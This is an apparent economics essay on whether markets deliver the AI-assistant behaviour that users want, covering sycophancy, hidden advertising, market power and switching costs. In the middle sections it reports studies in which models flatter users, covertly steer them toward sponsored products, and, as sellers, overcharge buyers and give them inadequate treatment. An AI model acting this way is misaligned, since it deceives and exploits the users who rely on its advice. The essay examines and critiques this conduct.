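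Other efficient rules do worse. In 1991, Lin Zhou showed that with two people and standard preferences, any efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets everything. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that with any number of people and at least as many goods, such a rule always gives everything to one person, although who it is may vary. For example, a third person's stated tastes might decide whether Ana or Ben gets everything. *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in many-agent economies* extends this result to many-person economies in general.

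Momi (2018), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with local preference domains*, shows that the result holds even if everyone's preferences are known to lie within an arbitrarily small range, again with at least as many goods as people. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the counterpart for voting. It states that only dictatorial voting rules are strategy-proof when three or more candidates can win.

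Buyers cannot manipulate the market if costs alone determine prices. For instance, when providers can convert capacity from one assistant to the other at no cost, Ana's spending does not move either price, so she has no reason to buy anything other than what she likes.

The problem also shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. With ten Anas, ten Bens and ten times the capacity, one Ana acting alone could gain the equivalent of only about 0.01% more of both assistants. The market rule is strategy-proof in the limiting case that theorists often study, an idealized economy with so many people that nobody affects prices.

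Hammond proves a converse. In such an economy, any rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous must return competitive equilibria. *Anonymous* means that the trades open to people do not depend on who they are. The theorem uses a slightly stronger form of efficiency and requires that nobody end up at the limit of what they could survive on or supply. It also requires a continuous range of possible people, in which gradual changes can turn any type of person into any other and demands change smoothly along the way.

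Hammond gives a counterexample in which that last condition does not hold. There are only two types of people, scholars who mostly want books and prodigals who mostly want luxuries. A rule gives the scholars plenty of books and the prodigals plenty of luxuries, but the prodigals' bundle is worth more at the going prices. If tastes differ enough, no scholar will pretend to be a prodigal. The rule is then strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous, yet it moves wealth from scholars to prodigals, which the market rule would not do.

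If the population also includes people with every mix of tastes in between, some of them will get slightly less wealth than others with nearly identical tastes. They can gain by claiming to have those others' tastes, because the other bundle suits them nearly as well and they get the extra wealth. The only way to stop this is to make wealth independent of stated tastes. If we drop anonymity, an efficient and strategy-proof rule can still redistribute based on things a government can observe, such as date of birth.

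The scholars-and-prodigals rule also fails if people can trade on the side. A scholar could claim the more valuable bundle and swap luxuries for books with a prodigal. Hammond shows that when groups can trade every good this way, the market rule is essentially the only anonymous rule they cannot manipulate. This version does not assume efficiency or a smooth range of people.

### How little people have to communicate

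Another way to single out the market rule is by how much people must communicate to use it. An announcer could propose prices and trades, and each person would check the proposal against their own preferences. The proposal stands if everyone accepts. For Ana and Ben, it takes two numbers, the relative price of the assistants and the amount of cautious capacity that Ana buys. These determine how much frank capacity she gives up, and Ben makes the opposite trade.

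In general, the number of numbers in a proposal is the number of people times one less than the number of goods. With a thousand people trading ten goods, a proposal contains 9,000 numbers. Fully describing even one person's preferences could take infinitely many.

According to Hammond, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed in 1974 that no procedure of this kind can use fewer numbers than the market if it always reaches efficient outcomes that leave nobody worse off than without trade. In 1982, James Jordan showed that only procedures equivalent to the market use so few. Both results need technical conditions to rule out procedures that pack several numbers into one, for example by interleaving their digits. They also count only the numbers needed to confirm an outcome, and finding it may take much longer.

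### Applying the theorems to an assistant's behavior

Most of these theorems are about private goods that people can buy in any amount. Time with an assistant fits reasonably well, because Ana can buy more or less of it. The assistant's behavior comes bundled with that time, so to apply the theorems to behavior, we have to treat each variant as a separate good, as the example of Ana and Ben does.

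Many users are presumably happy with one assistant and would not miss the others, which strains the condition that people always want some of every good. If someone uses only the frank assistant, we can infer that the cautious one is not worth its price to them, but not how far below the price its value falls. Hammond notes that without this condition, one of the monotonicity results fails, because a rule can satisfy its axioms and still choose something other than a competitive equilibrium. The theorems also assume a fixed list of goods, so they give no reason to think that providers will offer the variants people would like best.

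Local independence is also harder to accept for assistant behavior than for ordinary goods like bread. Suppose two users would make the same small trade-off between caution and frankness in their current assistant. A much franker assistant would merely irritate one of them, but it could seriously harm the other, who is going through a mental health crisis. A locally independent rule has to ignore this difference. A defender of the market can reply that nobody is forcing the second user to switch. That is a good reply as long as a cautious assistant remains on sale.

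The reply does not work for behavior that a provider fixes for everyone, such as OpenAI's root rules. Such shared behavior is closer to a public good, and *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2011) shows that strategy-proof rules for these economies are dictatorial.

The results on manipulation carry over best, at least for users. When an assistant has millions of users, no single user has a reason to misrepresent their preferences, but a provider with few rivals does. The results on communication carry over less well because they assume a separate price for every good. If one monthly fee covers everything an assistant does, a user who cancels may be objecting to its flattery, its refusals or its price, and the provider can't tell which from the cancellation alone.

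## Full information: whether users know what they are choosing

The first welfare theorem requires that buyers know what they are choosing. In the bread village they do, because anyone can tell white bread from rye. Someone choosing between two assistants can see how each one writes, but may never find out that one of them recommended a worse insurance policy because the insurer paid for the recommendation. If much of what matters about an assistant is hidden like this, people's purchases are poor evidence of what they want from it, and the equilibrium may be inefficient.

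### Search, experience and credence attributes

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished two kinds of product attribute. Buyers can judge a *search attribute*, such as the cut of a dress, before they buy, but they can judge an *experience attribute*, such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, added a third kind, the *credence attribute*, which buyers cannot judge even after use. Its example was surgery to remove an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased.

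An assistant has attributes of all three kinds:

| Kind | When a user can judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Within minutes, often for free | Tone, length of answers, number of warnings, refusals of common requests |
| Experience | After days or months of use | How often its code runs, how often it invents a source the user then looks for |
| Credence | Possibly never | Steering toward a sponsor's product, subtly wrong medical or legal advice |

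Users also differ in which qualities of an answer they can judge. A nurse may notice a wrong drug dose that a patient would miss. This is a problem for the market because people tend to ask for advice on the subjects where they are least able to judge it.

Trial periods let users judge search attributes well and experience attributes fairly well. Many users already try several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology-focused online communities and found that 82.4% of the 170 active users with complete answers had used two or more assistants in the past six months. Invented facts were among their most common frustrations, so users evidently learn something about reliability. But the survey could only record errors that people noticed, and its respondents probably notice more than most users do.

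### How hidden quality can undo a market

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can collapse when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose that many providers each offer an assistant worth between $0 and $30 a month to users, with values spread evenly over that range, and that each assistant costs its provider two thirds of that value to run. Every sale would create a gain. But users can't tell the assistants apart, so they will pay only the average value, $15.

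At a price of $15, any provider whose assistant costs more than that to run will leave, which removes every assistant worth more than $22.50. The rest are worth $11.25 on average. Once users realize this, they will pay only that much, and the assistants worth more than about $16.90 disappear too. Each round cuts the price by a quarter, until no assistant of any value is left on sale.

Assistants have not disappeared from the market, because users can see a good part of what they are paying for. A partial version of the problem is more plausible, in which providers compete hard on visible attributes and economize on hidden ones. A provider can win customers by spending on a pleasant tone, but may win none by making advice more accurate if nobody checks it.

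Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. All three have counterparts for assistants, though a brand name only gives a seller a reason to maintain quality if buyers can tell when they have received poor quality.

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that a government could reduce the remaining inefficiency without knowing the hidden qualities or anything else that the market doesn't. In general, they found, some combination of taxes and subsidies would make people better off without making anyone worse off.

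When buyers go by averages, each person's decision affects the average that everyone else faces, and no price reflects this effect. For instance, a user who checks an assistant's answers against other sources makes it riskier for the provider to cut corners, which also protects users who never check. Nobody pays the user for this, so users check too little. A small subsidy for checking would cause a little waste by distorting people's choices, but the waste grows roughly with the square of the subsidy, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. A 1% subsidy therefore causes about a hundredth of the waste of a 10% subsidy but provides about a tenth of the benefit. If the subsidy is small enough, the benefit exceeds the waste.

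This result removes the presumption that the market is efficient, but regulators can't use it alone to set the right subsidy. They would also have to estimate how quality responds to the subsidy, and they could easily get this wrong.

### Flattery that passes for advice

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It is hard to place in the table because users see the praise at once but can't easily tell whether a more candid adviser would have disagreed.

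Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans. On 2,000 posts where members of an online forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

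The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where forum members had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot to side with some participants and not with others.

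People who received the flattering version were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, about half apologized or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to use it again. A provider that trains its models on user ratings, or tries to maximize return visits, therefore has a reason to make them flatter users.

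The experiments compare endorsement only with criticism and include no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

Some users know that their assistant flatters them, and a defender of the market can say that they are choosing comfort, which is a perfectly good thing to choose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found positive feelings about its flattery in about 10% of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9%. For these users, flattery is close to a search attribute. However, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that they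 thought they were getting an outside opinion. People who want honest advice can therefore keep choosing an assistant that doesn't provide it.

Trial periods don't help much here and may make things worse. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that users tend to prefer flattering AI to AI that pushes back.

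Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning would help by having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

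The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again. They did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the estimates don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, slightly above the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worth detecting. The drop in interest could move some demand toward franker assistants, but the warnings give little protection to people who keep using the flattering one.

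### Advertising inside answers

Paid steering is a clearer case of a credence attribute, because few people would knowingly choose it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500 titles. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five frontier models.

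The table lists how many people picked a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the products a participant named as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
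| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Labels helped people spot the promotion, but the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

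The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book and attached more caveats to the others. People were more likely to end up with a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. This tactic is harder to guard against than exaggerated praise, which a reader can discount, because the reader can't see what praise the other books should have received.

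It is less clear how much this harmed people. Participants could give up their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. Another explanation is that the steering did little harm, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably as good as the rest.

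Real sponsors may have worse products to sell. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 frontier models. When an operator's instructions gently nudged the models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, most recommended it. The paper also reports that users can defend themselves with a short request. The best one tested cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. That is encouraging, but users will make the request only if they already suspect a problem.

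### Buying a diagnosis from the seller

Economists study credence attributes with a game in which the seller both diagnoses the buyer's problem and sells the fix, as a mechanic or a dentist does. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) runs this game with human and AI sellers.

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Buyers see the sellers' prices and either approach a seller or stay away and keep 1.6.

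The AI sellers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with instructions to maximize the seller's earnings. Without rules, they gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. In one version that price was 5, so a buyer's expected payoff was ½ × 10 − 5 = 0, and the buyer would have done better to stay away. Between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% for human sellers, most of whom were honest.

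Erlei also tested two rules. Under *verifiability*, buyers can confirm which treatment they received, and sellers must charge the matching price. Under *liability*, sellers must solve the problem. The table gives each market's total income as a fraction of the maximum possible. The ranges cover AI sellers with different background data.

| Rule | Human sellers | AI sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.37–0.38 |
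| Verifiability | 0.65 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.83–0.84 |

Liability closed the gap because buyers no longer had to judge the treatment. It serves the same purpose as Akerlof's guarantees, and it can work for credence attributes if a court or regulator can establish what went wrong, which is often impossible for advice. The AI sellers were instructed to be selfish, so the experiment is better evidence of what a self-interested operator could do with an assistant than of how assistants behave by default.

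The same study comes closest to testing published behavior specifications, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Without other rules, efficiency was 0.52 when buyers could not see the chosen objective and 0.74 when they could. Disclosure cut the share of buyers who chose a self-interested AI from 53% to 11% and raised the share who chose one instructed to maximize the combined earnings of buyer and seller from 20% to 58%.

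A specification can therefore inform users about behavior they would never observe, including credence attributes. But the disclosures in the experiment were always true, and the objective strongly shaped what the AI did. A published specification describes what a provider intends. Training may not fully produce that behavior, and an operator may add instructions that users never see. Unless someone checks, users cannot tell whether an assistant follows its specification, which makes compliance a credence attribute too.

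Reputation is the most common reply to such worries, and it works best for experience attributes. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. In some markets, buyers could recognize sellers who had served them badly. This often slightly reduced undertreatment and overcharging, but sellers more often gave expensive treatments to buyers who didn't need them, and there was no consistent effect on welfare.

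This makes some sense, because a buyer can tell when a problem remains unsolved but not when the treatment was excessive. The test was a hard one for reputation, though, because each buyer knew only their own history with a seller. Public reviews pool many people's experience, and Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for buyers of expert services. But reviews won't reveal steering that the reviewers didn't notice.

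### Noisy choices and the incentive to be alike

Independent testing can reveal things that reviews miss. Cheng and colleagues put thousands of personal dilemmas to 11 models and compared the answers with human judgments, which no single user could do. Publishing such results lets buyers look up some credence attributes before they choose. But a test of a provider's model won't detect an operator's private instructions. Testers also need a standard of good behavior other than what users like.

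Some of the best-known rankings don't have one. They show people two answers and count how often each model wins. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, analyze what happens when people choose imperfectly and providers try to win as often as possible. They assume that a user picks model *m*, whose answer has value *v*ₘ, with probability

exp(*v*ₘ/β) / Σ exp(*v*/β),

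where the sum covers all available models and β measures how noisy the choice is. With β near zero the user almost always picks the best model, and with a very large β the user picks at random.

Suppose two models have values 2 and 1 and β is 1. The user picks the better model with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The user's expected value is then 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73. With only the better model available, the user would get 2, so adding the worse model makes the user worse off.

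Improving the worse model can also make users worse off. If its value were 0, the user would pick it only 12% of the time and get an expected value of 1.76. Raising its value to 1 makes its answers better but also draws more users away from the better model, and the expected value falls to 1.73.

Variety can still help when models are good at different things. Suppose one model is worth 6 on one task and 8 on another, and a second model is worth 7 and 5. The second is worse overall, but adding it raises the expected total from 14 to about 14.6, because users mostly pick the better model for each task.

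These results depend on treating the noise in users' choices as error. Economists often treat it as taste, as Small and Rosen did in 1981. On that reading, the 27% who pick the lower-value model have their own reasons for liking it, and adding it raises expected welfare from 2 to log(e² + e), or about 2.31. The same sales figures are therefore consistent with a welfare gain of 0.31 if the noise is taste, or a loss of 0.27 if it is error. Taste is the more plausible reading for a search attribute such as tone, since users know what they are picking, but it is hard to see choosing a model with hidden steering or subtle mistakes as anything but error.

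Donahue and Raghavan then consider what providers will build. Suppose an existing model is worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a new provider can divide 12 points of value between them. If it puts 6 on each, it wins 73% of the time. If it puts all 12 on one task, it nearly always wins on that task and almost never on the other, averaging 50%. A provider that wants to win often will therefore spread its effort evenly. But users would gain much more from the specialized model, which would raise their expected total from 10 to about 17. The even model would raise it to about 11.5.

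Weaker entrants don't always have this incentive. With only 8 points, the new provider would win more often by specializing. The example also exaggerates the benefit of specializing, because it assumes that every extra point of value on a task is equally easy to achieve.

Two existing providers making small changes have a stronger incentive to become alike. One provider's gain in win rate is the other's loss, and a small improvement shifts the win rate most on the task where users are most evenly split. Both providers therefore want to improve on the same task, while users would gain most if the providers worked on different ones.

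Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding providers for each win in proportion to how much the answer is worth. In their model this encourages specialization, and in simulations with existing test scores it did at least as well for users as counting wins. A ranking could apply this by weighting each win by the user's rating of the answer. This should work for attributes that users can judge. But flattered users overrate the answers they get, so the ranking would reward flattery twice, through wins and through higher ratings.

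## No market power: few firms, few models and the cost of switching

Even users who know exactly what every assistant does can choose only among the assistants that providers decide to offer. *Market power* is a firm's ability to change its price or its product without losing all its customers. The first welfare theorem rules out market power by assuming that everyone takes prices as given, so a baker in the village who charges $3.10 for a $3 loaf sells no bread. An AI provider, however, can add a dollar to its subscription price, or a few more warnings to its medical answers, and keep most of its subscribers.

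### Why providers cannot be price-takers

Price-taking fails when a product has a large fixed cost, such as training a model. As in Hammond's fixed-cost example, a price equal to the cost of serving one more customer does not cover the cost of training. A provider that funds training from sales has to charge more, which it can do only if it has some market power. Otherwise, its subscribers would all leave for a slightly cheaper rival.

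Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, call monopoly power a necessary ingredient of markets like this one. Economists normally expect monopoly power to make a market too small. But here it also lets firms cover their fixed costs, so it is not obvious whether the market ends up with too much of a product or too little.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The companies that host such a model are close to being price-takers, but the developer paid to train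 it and has to recover that money in some other way, such as by selling related services.

Differences between products also create market power. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its previous model fell, but use of rival models did not obviously drop. Developers also kept paying $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the new Claude when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning). Fradkin can't tell whether developers were paying for quality that the test missed, for the brand, or for a better fit with their coding tools.

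Behavior is one of the ways in which assistants differ. Taboga mentions initiative, caution, amount of explanation and willingness to make assumptions. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, users of xAI's assistant Grok rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, while ChatGPT's users put its interface first. (Only 26 Grok users answered.)

The case for letting people buy the assistant they like depends on variants being different, but those differences can also give providers market power. The better a variant suits its users compared with the alternatives, the less credibly they can threaten to leave, and the more freely its provider can raise the price or change the design.

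### Designing for the customer about to leave

Market power is best known for raising prices. Michael Spence (1975) argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that it also distorts the product, because prices don't show how much a firm's more committed customers value quality.

When a firm makes a small improvement, it can raise its price only by what the improvement is worth to the *marginal* customer, the one who was only just willing to buy. Before subtracting costs:

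- Gain to the firm = number of customers × value of the improvement to the marginal customer
- Gain to society = number of customers × average value of the improvement to all customers

The two are equal only if the marginal customer happens to be typical.

For example, suppose three people value an assistant at $20, $21 and $22 a month, and serving them costs nothing. The provider charges $20 and earns $60. Better medical answers would cost the provider $6 and make the assistant worth $1 more to the first person, $9 more to the second and $6 more to the third, or $16 in total. To keep all three customers, the provider could then charge at most $21, which would leave it with $63 − $6 = $57. If it charged $28, it would lose the first customer and earn $56 from the other two, even before paying for the improvement. Both amounts are less than $60, so the provider leaves the medical answers as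 they are.

A firm may also make changes that lower its users' total welfare. Suppose 100 people pay the same subscription for a gentle assistant. Sixty are locked in, because they have years of saved conversations and would accept a noticeably worse assistant rather than start again. The other 40 can switch easily and are about to leave for a rival's franker assistant. If the provider makes its assistant franker, each locked-in user loses 5 units of welfare but stays, and each of the other 40 gains 2 and also stays. The provider keeps 40 subscriptions that it would have lost, so it makes the change. Users' total welfare falls by 60 × 5 − 40 × 2 = 220.

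Letting the 40 go would have been better. They would have gained their 2 each from the rival, and the 60 would have lost nothing, so users would have been better off by 80 in total. The subscription fees would have gone to the rival, but that only moves money from one firm to another.

Some evidence suggests that mobile users are a different group from other users, so designing for them could harm people who want different things. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. People whose main assistant was Claude were the most likely to rely on other assistants for some tasks (51%), and people whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely (38%). Claude's users were also younger, with an average age of 33 compared with 42 for Gemini's, and had higher incomes. These comparisons are between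 whole user bases, so they don't establish that the mobile users within each one are younger or richer, though that would not be surprising. Mobile users also respond only to changes they notice, which gives a provider little reason to improve anything hidden.

A regulator can't easily correct the distortion. According to Spence, it would need to know how much customers value quality on average, which it can't learn from sales figures. He suggests that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit as a percentage of its capital, may have some advantages when quality can vary. This encourages firms to invest more capital, which helps if quality depends on capital. It would do little to make AI assistants franker, because frankness doesn't require extra equipment.

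Market power can also give a provider a reason to make an assistant worse on purpose. Suppose ten nurses value an assistant at $30 each and ten casual users value it at $10 each. The provider can't tell them apart, and serving them costs nothing. If it sells a single version, it earns the most by charging $30, which brings in $300 from the nurses. Now suppose it adds a cheaper version that refuses detailed questions about drugs, which is worth $12 to a nurse and $8 to a casual user. It can sell this version for $8 and the full one for $26, and earn $340. The provider includes the refusals only to keep the nurses from buying the cheaper version, since in this example they protect nobody and would cost nothing to remove.

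Nobody is worse off than with the single version. The nurses pay $4 less, and the casual users get an assistant they otherwise wouldn't have. The outcome is still inefficient, because giving the casual users the full version would add $20 of value at no cost.

### Variants that nobody makes

Providers also decide which variants exist. Spence showed in 1976 that setup costs can keep a worthwhile product off the market, because a firm usually can't collect the product's full value to its buyers.

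Suppose ten people would value a new variant at an average of 8 more than the assistant they use now, but a provider could get them to pay only 5 each. The variant costs 60 to create. It should exist because it is worth 80 in total, but nobody makes it because it would bring in only 50.

A gap like this can arise because buyers differ and the provider has to charge them all the same price. If five of the ten people value the variant at 11 and the other five value it at 5, a price of 5 brings in 50 from all ten, and a price of 11 brings in 55 from the first five. No single price covers the cost of 60. Dixit and Stiglitz give a general test: a product is worth making if its revenue and its *consumer surplus*, which is what buyers gain beyond what they pay, together cover its cost. At a price of 5, the surplus is 6 for each of the five people who value the variant at 11, or 30 in all. Revenue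 and surplus then total 80, so the variant is worth making.

Markets can also make the opposite mistake and supply an assistant that adds less value than it costs to build. Suppose ten people pay 7 each for an assistant that costs nothing to serve. A rival could spend 60 on a near copy that each of them would value at 1 more. At the same price they would all switch, and the rival would earn 70, which more than covers its spending. But users would gain only 10 in total, and the existing provider would lose the 70. A market with large fixed costs may therefore supply several similar assistants for common tastes and none for unusual ones.

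The economist Joel Waldfogel calls people with unusual tastes *preference minorities*. In his research on American radio, he found that Black and white listeners mostly preferred different stations, and that Black listeners were better served in cities with larger Black populations. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), he argued that markets with fixed costs are more like voting than their defenders tend to admit, because what people can buy depends on how many others want it. In the bread village, 40 households wanted rye and got it. If only one household had wanted rye, and bakers had to make ten loaves at a time, that household would probably have had to eat white bread.

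Something similar can happen when a provider withdraws a variant. Some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its warm manner, campaigned to keep it, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzes their posts. Of the reasons they gave, 17.3% were about the lack of an equivalent alternative, and another 48.3% were about trust, style and their history with the model. The posts suggest that some users saw the replacements as a different product, but they are poor evidence of how many users missed GPT-4o, because they come from people who cared enough to campaign. If a model is closed, meaning that its developer has not published the weights, only the provider can decide to keep it running.

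### How far cheap variants help

A defender of the market can reply that these examples are out of date for AI because, although training a model is expensive, making a variant of one is not. An operator can write a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, in a few minutes. *Fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a set of examples, takes more work but is still far cheaper than training a new model. If the variant for ten people cost 10 instead of 60, it would easily pay for itself. Many assistants also let users save their own instructions, so a single user is enough to justify a variant.

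This is a strong reply for tone, length, frankness and the number of warnings. It also helps with the 60 locked-in users, who could ask the newly frank assistant to be gentle again. A setting that restored most of the old behavior would remove most of their loss.

But instructions work only within the provider's limits. A system prompt can't override OpenAI's root rules, so someone who objects to one has to find another provider. Instructions also can't make up for gaps in training, so if no developer has trained a model well in a small language, its speakers can't get better answers by asking for them. And a variant of a closed model becomes unavailable when the provider retires the underlying model.

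Open weights remove the provider's limits and the risk of withdrawal. But running a model takes chips, specialist staff and continuous monitoring, and Taboga describes the buyers who can manage this as an important but small subset. Everyone else depends on a company to do it for them. Open models are also expensive to train, so there are few of them, and a variant may inherit behavior from its original developer, such as the censorship Taboga mentions in some Chinese models. Fine-tuning can change such behavior, but somebody has to notice it and think it worth changing.

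### Market shares in 2026

How concentrated the market looks depends on the measure. Zou asked American users which assistant they relied on for most of their tasks. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users worldwide. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers visits to the websites and apps of six assistants.

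| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% | Tech Newsday |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |

Someone who opens Gemini once a month and ChatGPT every day counts as one monthly user of each but adds far more sessions to ChatGPT. This is probably why ChatGPT's lead is so much larger in the last row. Sessions show where conversations take place, while monthly users are a better guide to how many people have an alternative at hand.

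All three measures show a concentrated market. A standard index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The monthly-user figures give a score of at least 3,000, and Zou's survey gives about 4,100. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The leading firm can lose share quickly even in a highly concentrated market. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Competition is also closer for some tasks than for others. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 39% of users who wrote code, and Claude for 33%. A provider that neglects programmers therefore risks losing them sooner than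 it would lose its average user.

### Trying another assistant and leaving the old one

Surveys and app data appear to differ on how many people use several assistants. Awan and colleagues found that more than four in five did, and in Zou's survey four in five had at least tried a second one. But Nolan, citing Apptopia, reports that only one in five users has several AI apps in use.

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Awan and colleagues asked technology enthusiasts about the past six months, and Zou's four in five includes people who tried a second assistant and gave up on it. An app tracker can miss someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Gemini in a browser at work. By Zou's stricter measure, about 43% of people rely on different assistants for different kinds of task. Yet 86% of the people surveyed had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least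 63% had used both. Many people evidently use a second assistant now and then but don't depend on it.

A user can easily try another AI assistant by opening a new browser tab, so Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible. But leaving the old assistant can mean losing its memory of past conversations, saved preferences and uploaded files, which Zou describes as a growing cost of switching. Taboga also counts the work businesses put into connecting a model to their other software, setting its permissions, and testing prompts that suit it.

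Habit may also matter. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues see this as a sign that people grow attached to their first assistant. But people who started elsewhere may have been harder to please, or may still prefer the assistant they started with.

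In the same survey, 69 paying ChatGPT users said what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. A price-taking firm would lose everyone, so OpenAI has some market power. It may not have much, because if people did as they said, the subscribers who kept their plan would bring in 0.435 × 1.25, or about 54%, of the earlier revenue, plus whatever the others paid for cheaper plans. People often overstate how they would react to a price rise, and the survey had no similar question about a change in the assistant's behavior.

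### Prices of closed and open models

Businesses that build on AI models can compare prices more easily than consumers can, but for a long time they paid a large premium for closed models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models processed roughly 80% of the tokens.

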